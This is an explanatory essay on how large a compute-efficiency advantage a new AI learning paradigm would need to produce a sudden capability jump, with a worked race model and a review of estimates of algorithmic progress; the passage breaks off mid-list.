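# How large an efficiency edge a new AI paradigm needs to cause a sudden jump in capability

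## What counts as a jump, and how efficiency is measured

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models. A developer makes one by training a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict enormous amounts of text. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training software strengthens the behavior that scored well. These systems have improved both because developers pay for bigger training runs and because researchers find methods that get more capability out of each run.

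Some researchers doubt that this approach will lead to AI that can do everything people can. They expect a new paradigm, a different learning method that needs far less computing power or data. Such a paradigm might make AI capability jump within months, or it might only slightly bring forward what was coming anyway. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), expects a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI to emerge suddenly into an unprepared world. Paul Christiano, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expect mostly continuous progress, in which somebody builds a slightly worse version of any powerful system first.

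Who is right depends on four quantities, each of which needs a unit: how large the new method's efficiency edge is, how fast the established approach improves in the meantime, how long the new method takes to grow from a small working version to full size, and how much a gain in efficiency increases ability.

### Compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed rather than a total. People write the totals as powers of ten and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the largest training run it lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Academic experiments that compare learning methods may stop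 at 10¹⁸, some 500 million times less. This gap matters because new methods are usually first tested at the small end.

A scaling law is a curve of performance against compute. Researchers train a series of models by the same method, each with more compute than the last, record how well each one does, and fit a line through the results. Performance here usually means loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. For language models the curve comes close to a power law:

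loss = L₀ + k × C⁻ᵃ

C is training compute. L₀ is a floor on the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The constant k sets the height of the curve, and the exponent *a* sets how steeply loss falls. If *a* is 0.1, for example, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor, and the next factor of ten removes a fifth of what remains. Adding a fixed amount of compute therefore reduces loss by less each time, but multiplying compute by a fixed factor always removes the same proportion of the loss above the floor, which is why nearly every figure in this subject is given as a multiple.

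### The efficiency edge

If method A needs 30 units of compute to reach a certain score and method B needs only 10, B's efficiency edge over A is 30 ÷ 10, or 3. With both methods drawn on the same graph and compute along the bottom, the edge is the horizontal distance between their curves. The edge compares how much compute the methods need, so an edge of 3 does not make B three times as good as A at anything. With 30 units, B does as well as A would with 90, provided that the edge is still 3 at that higher score.

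The literature calls this the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined it in order to compare ways of improving a model after its main training. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Add the improvement and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to reach the second result.
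4. Divide C′ by C.

An edge in data works the same way, with words or examples in place of operations.

The size of an efficiency edge depends on the task, and a method can have an enormous edge on a narrow task but only a small one in general. Davidson and colleagues examined one combination in which a model was trained further on carefully cleaned technical text and then took a majority vote among its own answers. The gain was more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks, but on two broader science and engineering benchmarks they could establish only that it was above 6. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the training compute, because extra compute tends to help with everything.

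The edge can also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replace the single number with a function, f(C), where the new method needs only C ÷ f(C) compute to match what the old one does with C. If the two methods' curves are parallel, f is constant. If the new method's curve is steeper, f grows as training runs grow. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, and measured an edge of about 8 at an easy performance target and 29 at a harder one. A modest edge in a small test may therefore become a large one at full scale. It may also shrink, because a new method could instead make the curve less steep, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out.

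The size of an efficiency edge also depends on the baseline. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so building larger Transformers counts as efficiency progress when the LSTM is the baseline, even if nobody invents anything, but not when the Transformer is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that, in general, a rate of progress can look exponential against one baseline and be zero against another. The relevant baseline for a new paradigm is the best current version of the established approach, because a comparison with something five years old overstates the edge.

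The measure fails when the old method could not reach the result with any amount of compute, because there is no C′ to divide by. *Foom & Doom 1* takes the view that language models will never found and run a large company unaided, however much their developers scale them. If that is right, the edge for such tasks is infinite, and a finite figure would describe only the tasks that both methods can do.

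### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the method's efficiency relative to a fixed reference, so it accounts for both bigger runs and better methods. If method A is the reference and method B is three times as efficient, 10 units of compute used on B equal 30 units of effective compute.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown gave an early definition of effective compute in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). It is the compute that would have been needed to reach 2018 capabilities by scaling up 2012 models without improving the methods. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold and effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, so better methods contributed a factor of 25.

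*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same calculation for recent language models. Training compute has grown about 4.5 times a year, and the compute needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of about 3 each year. Together, these make effective compute grow more than tenfold a year, from the main training phase alone. The incumbent rate is the yearly growth in the established approach's effective compute from all sources. A new approach has to beat an established one that keeps improving at this rate. The paper also cautions that compute and better methods complement each other, so multiplying them may not give a reliable result when only one increases by many orders of magnitude.

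### Jumps, counted in years

AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for leaps, defined a jump, or discontinuity, as progress well above the extrapolated trend within a short time. It measured the size of a jump as the number of years of progress at the previous rate that happened at once, so that it could compare technologies as different as ships, explosives and superconductors.

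AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* has a worked example. Five years ago some technology stood at 600 units, and it had been gaining 2 units a year. Now a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years did go by, so the jump is 95 years:

jump = (gain since the last record ÷ previous yearly gain) − years elapsed

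On an exponential trend, the same calculation measures progress in multiples instead of units. The subtraction at the end ensures that if a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress all at once, the jump is zero.

AI Impacts reports jumps equal to ten or more years of progress, and describes those of a hundred or more as large. It calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judged it to be a clear break with an established trend, because when a trend is noisy or the data are sparse, a new point will often fall far from the trend line. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a jump of a bit over five years for chess programs in 2007, which is below the ten-year threshold. The group also excludes firsts, such as a factory making the first scooter of a new brand, because going from zero scooters to one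 equals infinitely many years of progress but is uninteresting.

The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against, and choosing that trend takes judgement. AI Impacts assumes a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly follow some other shape. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) includes an example where this choice matters a great deal. The Great Eastern, a giant Victorian steamship, was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic curve that earlier warships had followed more closely.

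### What people mistake for a jump

Progress can speed up without a jump in level, which is a change of slope. For example, the yearly gain in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the arrival of jet-propelled vehicles, yet AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no jump of more than ten years against the straight line through all the records. Grace describes how the slope can change without any sudden development, when a newer technology that has been improving steadily from far below overtakes the old one. The overall record then bends sharply, but anyone who had followed the newer technology could have seen the change coming. A jump and a change of slope can also occur together. The superconductor behind a 140-year jump in 1987 also marked the point at which the record temperature began to climb by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41.

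Fast progress alone does not count as a jump either. Matthew Barnett's example in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) is generative adversarial networks, an earlier technique for producing images. They produced poor black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018, but no single project was far ahead of the one before it. The term "slow takeoff" can obscure this distinction. "Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, and people who predict a slow one may still expect it to be very fast by ordinary standards, as Scott Alexander complains in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. AI Impacts also does not strictly count a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research as a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, though it concedes that the loop could look much like one from the outside.

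Secrecy can produce a jump that exists only in the public record. If a developer improves a model in small monthly steps for two years, publishes nothing, and then releases it, outsiders see two years of progress at once, while the developer's own logs show only the small steps. This is why AI Impacts holds that a complete metric has to specify how the information reaches the observer. The effect can also arise without secrecy. When AI Impacts knows only that some progress happened between 2010 and 2015, it records all of it under 2015. A surprise release may matter a great deal to governments and rivals, who lose warning time, but it is not evidence that anyone has found a more efficient method.

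### What an edge of 100 is worth

If a new method has an efficiency edge of 100, its owners can match the best model in the world with a hundredth of the compute. Alternatively, they can use the same compute to build a model that would take everyone else a hundred times as much.

But suppose also that the effective compute of the established approach multiplies by 20 every year. This round number is plausible, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts GPT-4 at 100,000 to a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, which came out around four years earlier, or roughly 18 to 32 times a year. The established approach then gains a factor of 20 in one year and 400 in two, passing 100 after about a year and a half. So an edge of 100 is a jump equal to about a year and a half of the established approach's progress, and even that assumes the new method gets the largest available computers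 on its first day.

These conversions are simple arithmetic, not published estimates. On this trend, a new method would need to be about ten trillion times more efficient to produce a ten-year jump, the smallest that AI Impacts would report. That threshold suits bridges and steamships, but it is far too high for a field that moves this fast, because even one or two years of progress arriving at once could be serious.

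## How an efficiency edge converts into years of progress

In a 2025 reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt suggested a lower bar for AI than ten years. Greenblatt counted a jump in capability as huge if it equals at least two years of overall AI progress, and estimated that two years of progress multiplies effective compute by perhaps 400. That implies a 20-fold increase each year under the existing paradigm.

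The threshold is sensitive to that rate, because an edge worth two years of progress equals the rate squared. The figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imply a rate of 13.5 times a year, at which an edge of about 180 would be worth two years. At 32 times a year, the top of the range between GPT-2 and GPT-4, it would take an edge of about 1,000. So 400 is a reasonable but rough middle figure.

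The figure also doesn't include the time needed to scale up the new approach, during which the established approach keeps improving. A fuller conversion has to compare the progress of both approaches over that period.

### A model of the race

The model that follows is simple arithmetic and comes from no published source. It counts in orders of magnitude, so that factors which multiply become numbers that add. A factor of 10 is 1, a factor of 1,000 is 3, and a factor of 400 is about 2.6. There are six quantities:

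- c is the yearly growth of the largest training runs.
- a is the yearly improvement in the methods of the established approach (a growth rate here, not the exponent of a scaling law).
- b is the yearly improvement in the methods of the new approach.
- E is the new approach's efficiency edge at equal compute, on the day its first small version works.
- d is how far the compute of that first version falls short of the largest training run.
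- T is the scale-up period in years.

We count the established approach's effective compute from zero on that first day. After *t* years, bigger runs have added *ct* and better methods have added *at*, for a total of (*c* + *a*)*t*.

The new approach starts at E − d, because it is ahead on efficiency and behind on compute. If its edge is 1,000 and its first version uses a ten-thousandth of the compute of the largest run, E − d is 3 − 4 = −1. The first version then performs like an established model trained with a tenth of the largest run's compute. From there its developers close the shortfall, at d/T a year if they do so evenly. The largest runs also grow by c a year, and its methods improve by b a year. After t years it stands at:

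E − d + (d/T + c + b)t

Subtracting the established approach's (c + a)t gives the new approach's lead at any time up to T:

lead = E − d + (d/T + b − a)t

The growth of the largest runs, c, has dropped out, because both approaches draw on the same expanding supply of computers. When the scale-up ends, t equals T and the shortfall is gone:

final lead = E + (b − a)T

Dividing a lead by the incumbent rate, c + a, turns it into years of progress. For a jump worth D years, the edge therefore has to satisfy:

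E ≥ D(c + a) + (a − b)T

The first term is the jump, and Greenblatt's figure of 400 is this term alone with D = 2. The second term is how much the new approach loses relative to the established one during the scale-up if its methods improve more slowly. The model already accounts for the elapsed years that AI Impacts subtracts, because the established approach stays on its trend throughout.

The shortfall d does not appear in the last formula, so if T stays the same, a method that starts out tiny ends up just as far ahead as one that starts out large. The shortfall does affect when the new approach overtakes the old one and how abruptly.

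### The same edge as a slope and as a jump

Suppose the largest training runs grow fivefold a year (c = 0.7) and established methods improve fourfold a year (a = 0.6), for a combined 20-fold gain each year. A new method arrives with an edge of 1,000 (E = 3). Its first version uses a ten-thousandth of the largest run's compute (d = 4), it improves as fast as the established methods (b = 0.6), and scaling it up takes two years.

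The lead, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, is then −1 + 2t after t years. The new approach starts ten times behind, draws level after six months, and is 1,000 times ahead after two years, which is worth 2.3 years of progress. It builds that lead over 18 months. Before the new approach overtakes, the effective compute of the world's best model multiplies by about 1.3 each month. Afterwards it multiplies by about 1.9 each month, two and a half times the old pace in orders of magnitude. People would certainly notice the faster growth, but capability doesn't leap in any single month.

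If the scale-up instead takes three months and everything else stays the same, the new approach overtakes the old one after about three weeks and reaches its full lead about ten weeks later. That lead is still 1,000 times, or 2.3 years of ordinary progress, but the best model's effective compute now multiplies by 28 each month as the lead grows. The field covers about two and a half years of ordinary progress in those ten weeks, which looks like a jump to anyone outside the developer.

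When both sets of methods improve equally fast, the time from overtaking to full lead is T × E/d, so a new approach that starts with less compute gains its lead faster if the scale-up takes the same time. If the first version were an academic experiment of 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would be 8.7 orders of magnitude short of the largest run that Epoch AI lists, rather than 4. With the same edge of 1,000 and the same two-year scale-up, it would overtake the old methods only after almost 16 months and then gain its entire lead in the remaining eight. The size of the edge determines how far ahead the new approach finishes, but how abruptly it gains that lead depends on d/T, the speed at which its developers multiply its compute.

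If the edge E is larger than the shortfall d, there is no wait. With a shortfall of 10,000, a method with an edge above 10,000 beats every existing model as soon as its first small version works. A small team starting from scratch needs an edge this large to overtake the whole industry, unless it first gets much more compute.

The two-year case also looks gradual only because the developers train models of every size along the way. To close the shortfall and keep up with growing training runs, they would have to train a model ten times larger about every four and a half months. If they used the method only on small models for nearly two years and then went straight to the largest computers, the whole lead would appear in one step.

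In the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Tom Davidson accepts Christiano's argument that a slightly worse AI will come before any extremely capable one. But he concludes from it only that progress will be continuous, since the slightly worse AI could come a year earlier or a second earlier. In the three-month case above, a slightly worse version exists at every moment, but it is only a few days old.

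### When the newcomer's methods stand still

A new approach may have few researchers, and they may spend the whole scale-up getting it to run at a larger size. If its methods do not improve at all during a two-year scale-up (b = 0), a two-year jump requires an initial edge of 2 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.8 orders of magnitude, or about 6,300 instead of 400. The edge must be larger because the established methods become about 16 times more efficient in those two years. An initial edge of 1,000 would be worth 1.4 years of progress rather than 2.3. If the scale-up took five years, the same edge would be worth nothing, because the established approach would have caught up just as the new one reached full size.

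The table applies the same formula to other cases, with c = 0.7 and a = 0.6 throughout. Its figures are calculations, not estimates from any source.

| Size of jump | Edge needed if both sets of methods improve equally fast | Edge needed if new methods stand still for a 1-year scale-up | Edge needed if new methods stand still for a 2-year scale-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 80 | 320 |
| 2 years | 400 | 1,600 | 6,300 |
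| 3 years | 8,000 | 32,000 | 130,000 |
| 10 years | 10 trillion | 40 trillion | 160 trillion |

The bottom row is the AI Impacts standard, a ten-year jump, which requires an efficiency edge of 13 orders of magnitude even in the most favorable column. A method with that edge could match a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP using 5 × 10¹³ FLOP. Davidson's report puts an A100, an Nvidia chip that then rented for about a dollar an hour, at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. So a ten-year jump would mean reproducing one of the world's leading models in half a second on a single rented chip. Someone who finds that implausible can still expect a jump of two or three years.

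The newcomer's methods could also improve faster than the established ones, since a field that few people have worked on may have many easy improvements left. If the newcomer's methods improve tenfold a year (b = 1), a two-year jump after a two-year scale-up needs an edge of only about 60. The lead would keep widening after the scale-up, so the capability trend would become steeper as well as jump.

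The incumbent rate may also change. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) covers the period between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Davidson guesses that effective compute will probably grow more than fivefold a year in that period and could grow a hundredfold, partly because AI will be doing some of the research. A 400-fold edge equals 3.7 years of progress at fivefold annual growth and 1.3 years at hundredfold growth. The same invention therefore produces a smaller jump, measured in years, if it arrives when the incumbent paradigm is already improving very fast.

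### Improvements that both approaches can use

The model assumes that the two approaches share no improvements, but in practice they would share some. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) count almost everything except hardware as AI software: the network design, the training algorithm, techniques for getting good data, and the tools and extra programs that developers put around a finished model. A new learning method would replace the training algorithm and perhaps the network design, but it could probably keep a good part of the rest. If half of the established approach's yearly improvement carried over, b would be 0.3 rather than 0, and the edge needed for a two-year jump after a two-year scale-up would fall from 6,300 to 1,600.

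The leading developers might also add the new method to their existing large language models. If the method keeps its full edge there, the best AI in the world still jumps by the full amount, possibly sooner, because these developers already own the largest computers. But no newcomer gets ahead of them. Whether a new paradigm causes a jump depends on how far the best model moves above the trend, which is a separate question from whether an outsider takes the lead.

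The jump may split into smaller ones if developers can quickly add part of the new approach's edge to the established approach. Suppose the edge is a factor of 1,000 and they can add half of it, measured in orders of magnitude. That half is a factor of about 30, worth 1.2 years of progress. The pure version of the new approach brings another 1.2 years when it reaches full size. Observers would then see two moderate jumps with a gap between them rather than a single jump of 2.3 years.

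This is also why a new paradigm has to be compared with the established approach's extrapolated trend, not its latest models. Once developers see that a method will lose, they may stop funding it. The winner's lead over the last model built with that method then grows every month, even if overall progress has returned to its usual pace.

The model also has a constant edge, although edges can change with scale. In the two-year case, the new approach's compute grows by 5.4 orders of magnitude. If its edge grew or shrank by a fifth of an order of magnitude for each order of magnitude of compute, an edge of 1,000 in the first small test could end up as 12,000 or as 83. An edge of 12,000 is worth a little over three years of progress, and an edge of 83 is worth about a year and a half. Even a perfectly run small test therefore gives only a rough idea of the jump to come.

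### When no amount of compute is enough

Greenblatt cautioned that the figure of 400 might not be meaningful, because current approaches may have qualitative limits. If no amount of compute lets the established approach match the new one, the efficiency edge is undefined.

Under the scaling law, a new method's efficiency edge can grow without limit if the old method has a higher floor on its loss. With an exponent of 0.1, the old method needs 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times more compute to halve its remaining distance to the floor. So each time the target moves halfway closer to that floor, the new method's edge grows by about another factor of 1,000, and at the floor it becomes infinite. Near the floor, an enormous measured edge may reflect only a small difference in performance. An edge of a million is much less impressive on a test where the old method is near its floor than on one where it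 is still improving quickly.

This problem came up in a discussion under a post by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. The post was about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. It allowed for a major paradigm shift that brings massive progress without much increase in effective compute. A reader objected that this was impossible by definition, because any rise in capability counts as a rise in effective compute. The reader suggested that the author might have meant that no amount of compute in the old paradigm would be enough.

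A new paradigm might bring more than ten years of progress at the 2020–2025 rate, and more than ten orders of magnitude of effective compute as measured in the old paradigm. But people working inside the new paradigm might see its efficiency improve by only a couple of orders of magnitude, because each efficiency gain there adds much more capability. For example, doubling compute in the new paradigm might help as much as multiplying it by 1,000 does today.

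With those numbers, a tenfold increase in compute inside the new paradigm is worth about ten orders of magnitude in the old one. Training runs that grow fivefold a year would, even without better methods, add about seven orders of magnitude of old-style effective compute each year, which is more than five years of progress at the old rate of 20-fold a year. Progress would therefore be much faster even if there were no jump when the new paradigm took over. Old-style effective compute is the right measure of how far progress has departed from the trend, because the trend consists of old-paradigm results, but the new paradigm's own scaling curve is more useful for predicting what it will do next.

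Forecasts of an efficiency edge also need to allow for an infinite one, where no amount of compute would let the established approach do the tasks. Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of how much compute human-level AI would take with the ideas of the time, let users put some of their probability on no amount being enough. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes this as a separate bucket alongside the finite estimates. A forecast of an efficiency edge could do the same. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance to an edge between 10 and 10,000 on a given set of tasks and a 30% chance to the established approach never being able to do them, without averaging the two into one number, which would be meaningless.

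Eth and Davidson separate efficiency improvements, which get the same result from less compute, from capability improvements, which let an AI do something new or do it better. They admit the boundary is fuzzy, since a developer can usually use an efficiency gain to build a larger and more capable model. But some improvements are hard to convert from one kind to the other. Their example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting its model GPT-3.5 for helpful conversation and giving it a simple interface. They doubt anyone can say how much progress that was. A new paradigm could easily combine a measurable edge on tasks that both approaches can do with new abilities that can't be expressed as a multiple. AI Impacts' rule against counting firsts is sensible for scooters, but in this case it would exclude the most important part of the jump.

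### How formal models treat a one-off gain

Several researchers have built mathematical models of how fast AI will improve as it approaches and passes human ability, but most of these models don't include a calculation like the one above.

The best-known example is Davidson's compute-centric model, published in 2023 by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software quality, the amount of computing a dollar buys, and the number of dollars spent. Every improvement in methods counts as an increase in software quality. The model estimates how long it takes to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess is that this requires 10,000 times more effective compute, or four orders of magnitude.

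In the simplest version of the calculation, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so covering the distance takes eight years. Adding AI's own contribution to research and to the economy shortens this to five years in the best-guess scenario. The median across thousands of Davidson's simulations with varying assumptions is about three years.

Adding a one-off gain by hand is again plain arithmetic, not a result of the model. If a method with a 1,000-fold efficiency edge reaches full scale just as the period begins, it covers three of the four orders of magnitude at once. The simplest version then takes two years instead of eight. At today's rate of 20-fold a year, the same gain would shorten the period from about three years to about nine months.

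Davidson does not do this, because the framework assumes that people will reach human-level AI by improving and scaling the current paradigm, without discovering a new one. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander counts sixteen main parameters and fifty additional ones in the model. The most abrupt change they describe is in the growth rate of spending, which rises sharply at a "wake up" point, when investors realize how valuable AI is. None of the parameters represents a sudden gain in efficiency.

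Davidson instead adjusts the final probabilities by judgement. Open Philanthropy's summary gives about a 6% chance of a jump, somewhere around the human range of ability, worth more than ten years of progress at previous rates. It also adds about ten percentage points to the chance that the whole transition takes under a year, mostly because of possible jumps. This figure is presumably higher than 6% because a jump worth less than ten years can still cover most of a four-order-of-magnitude gap.

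The 6% is easy to misread today. If "previous rates" means the half an order of magnitude a year in Davidson's simplest calculation, ten years of progress is a 100,000-fold edge. At 20-fold a year, it is a ten-trillion-fold edge. Compute and methods have both improved faster than Davidson expected, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). A probability for a jump "worth ten years" therefore means little unless the forecaster also states the yearly rate of progress they assume.

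Even without jumps, the model often produces a very fast transition. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson found that the simulations met this test 74% of the time when human-level AI was hard to train, and 49% of the time when training it took about 100,000 times less compute. So a sudden economic transformation would not by itself be evidence of a new paradigm.

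Alexander contrasts Davidson's picture with that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long expected AI to take off suddenly. By his account, the institute thinks somebody might find a paradigm so much better than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) that all the arguments about compute become irrelevant. They do become irrelevant if the edge is infinite, or so large that the first small version already beats everything else. For an edge of 400 or even 6,300, compute still matters a great deal, because it determines how far the new approach has to scale and how many years of progress the edge is worth.

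The AI Futures Project's model instead starts from the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. It extrapolates that trend to estimate how much effective compute it will take to fully automate coding. In the model, research effort improves software, ideas get harder to find, and AI gradually takes over more of the research. This feedback can produce explosive progress, but the model has no separate term for a new paradigm. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters who built it, asks whether it should include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of the trend.

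That would capture a paradigm whose methods keep improving faster, but not one that is simply 1,000 times more efficient from the start. A model that allows for new paradigms needs to include changes in both the yearly rate and the level of efficiency. Kokotajlo also expects paradigm shifts to come soon after AI has greatly accelerated AI research. The incumbent rate would then already be far above today's, so a given edge would be worth fewer years. But Kokotajlo also suggests that jumps could be sharper if human-level AI takes a long time to arrive. Vast amounts of compute would have piled up by then, and the first methods to reach human level would be inefficient, leaving plenty of room for a better method and plenty of computers to run it.

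Eth and Davidson list new paradigms among the sources of software progress, but model that progress as one continuous quantity. They state that their argument for a software explosion does not rely on a discontinuous jump. *Pseudocode for the model*, an undated outline of another takeoff simulation, comes closer to modelling separate discoveries. It begins with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own running time and expected multiplier on efficiency. The multipliers come from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, so a single experiment could in principle bring a very large gain. How often that happens depends on the spread the modeller chooses.

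Modelling progress as a smooth curve can completely hide sudden gains. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of finding a method with an edge of 1,000. On average this adds 0.15 orders of magnitude to yearly progress, so a modeller could raise the yearly improvement in methods from 0.6 to 0.75 orders of magnitude and get the correct long-run total. The simulation would show slightly faster progress every year, when in reality there would be no extra progress in 19 years out of 20 and 2.3 years' worth in the other one. Past measurements of progress already average over any large discoveries made during the period they cover. Adding the chance of a new paradigm to such a trend therefore counts part of its effect twice, unless the new gain is bigger than the ones already in the record.

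## Observational studies: how fast the established approach improves

The figure of 20-fold a year is the product of two estimates, one of how fast training runs grow and one of how fast methods improve. Outsiders can't observe either rate directly, because developers rarely publish how much compute a model took or how they trained it. Researchers therefore collect what is public about existing models, such as release dates, approximate compute and test scores, and infer how much of the improvement came from each cause.

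### Growth of the largest training runs

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* put the growth in training compute at about 4.5 times a year. Since then, the best models have not always come from the largest runs. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because it had concentrated on post-training, the stage after text prediction that includes reinforcement learning, and applied it to a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to go back to a larger run. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

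Anthropic's models fit the same pattern. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and often far less. These include models that advanced the frontier. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.

So the compute behind the best model has probably grown more slowly than fivefold a year recently. If capability did not slow down, better methods must account for more of the incumbent rate. That makes a sudden jump harder for a rival, which can buy the same computers as everyone else but doesn't automatically get the same methods. Suppose the rate is still 20-fold a year but all of it comes from methods. By the formula in the previous section, a rival whose methods stand still during a two-year scale-up would then need an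 edge of 160,000 for a two-year jump, instead of 6,300.

Some of this shift may come from how researchers count compute. Developers often use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, but researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute, which makes that model look more efficient than it is.

### Estimates of progress in methods

The best-known estimate, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), is now mostly of historical interest. They collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published or newly measured scores on three standard collections of text. About 231 had enough information to use. They took a scaling law that predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on, and added a term for the year. The term treats a later model as if it were larger and had seen more text. They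 estimated progress by fitting the size of this yearly increase to the data.

They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted the scores of models left out of the fitting. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That means it fell by a factor of 2.8 per year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement than better methods did.

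Later studies mostly give higher numbers and much wider ranges. Ho's review for Epoch AI divides them by technique. Some researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Aaron Scher used this method in 2025 and got a median estimate of 16 times a year. Others fit a statistical model to compute, capability and date together, as Ho and colleagues had done. In a 2025 study by Ho and coauthors, the estimate was 6, 10 or 20 times a year, depending on how they analysed the data.

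Fitting a trend line to only a handful of models can give absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If that happened every month, efficiency would improve 240 million-fold a year. Errors in the statistical models are harder to spot. One of Ho's own papers assumed that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate, or could instead be faster.

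Ho's best guess, including post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is higher than the older figure of 3 mainly because *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* left out post-training. Ho attributes a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks to the first reasoning models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. That gain was a one-off, and public data on post-training compute are too sparse to give a yearly rate, so the best guess is largely judgement.

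A direct comparison of two models gives a lower figure. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores to estimate that training efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

### What moved the best models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) separated progress by the best models from progress at a fixed level of performance. They analyzed scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used regression to predict a model's score from its training compute, release period and developer, and attributed any difference the regression didn't explain to the individual model.

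Methods that everyone shared improved efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the improvement was about 3.5 times a year, close to the older estimates. But the regression coefficients show that all of the gain came by the middle period. An annual rate based on these data could therefore be anything from zero to very high, depending on which period the calculation starts from.

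Developers differed widely in efficiency. The most efficient needed about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers did, and even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Yet compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and it had grown about 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5.

The 5,000 figure is doubtful. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the largest run that Epoch AI lists. GPT-4.5 also looks unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model in their analysis, as it would if the compute estimate were too high. When they repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute was still the main driver. This is good evidence about 2023 and 2024 but weaker evidence about 2026, because they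 left out reasoning models and their data end before the recent period in which capability rose without much growth in compute.

Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. But a new approach has to beat the best models, and a technique that reduces the compute needed to match last year's models may do little for the best ones. Distillation, for example, trains a small model on a larger one's output. It can cut the compute needed for a known capability by a factor of thirty or more, but somebody has to train the large model first.

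### Byrnes's case for a much lower rate

Steven Byrnes thinks most of what people call algorithmic progress is mislabeled. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) estimates that the core learning method improved less than tenfold from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between making a model larger and training it on more text.

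The tenfold figure is a rough product:

- Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, gave a factor of 2 or perhaps 3.
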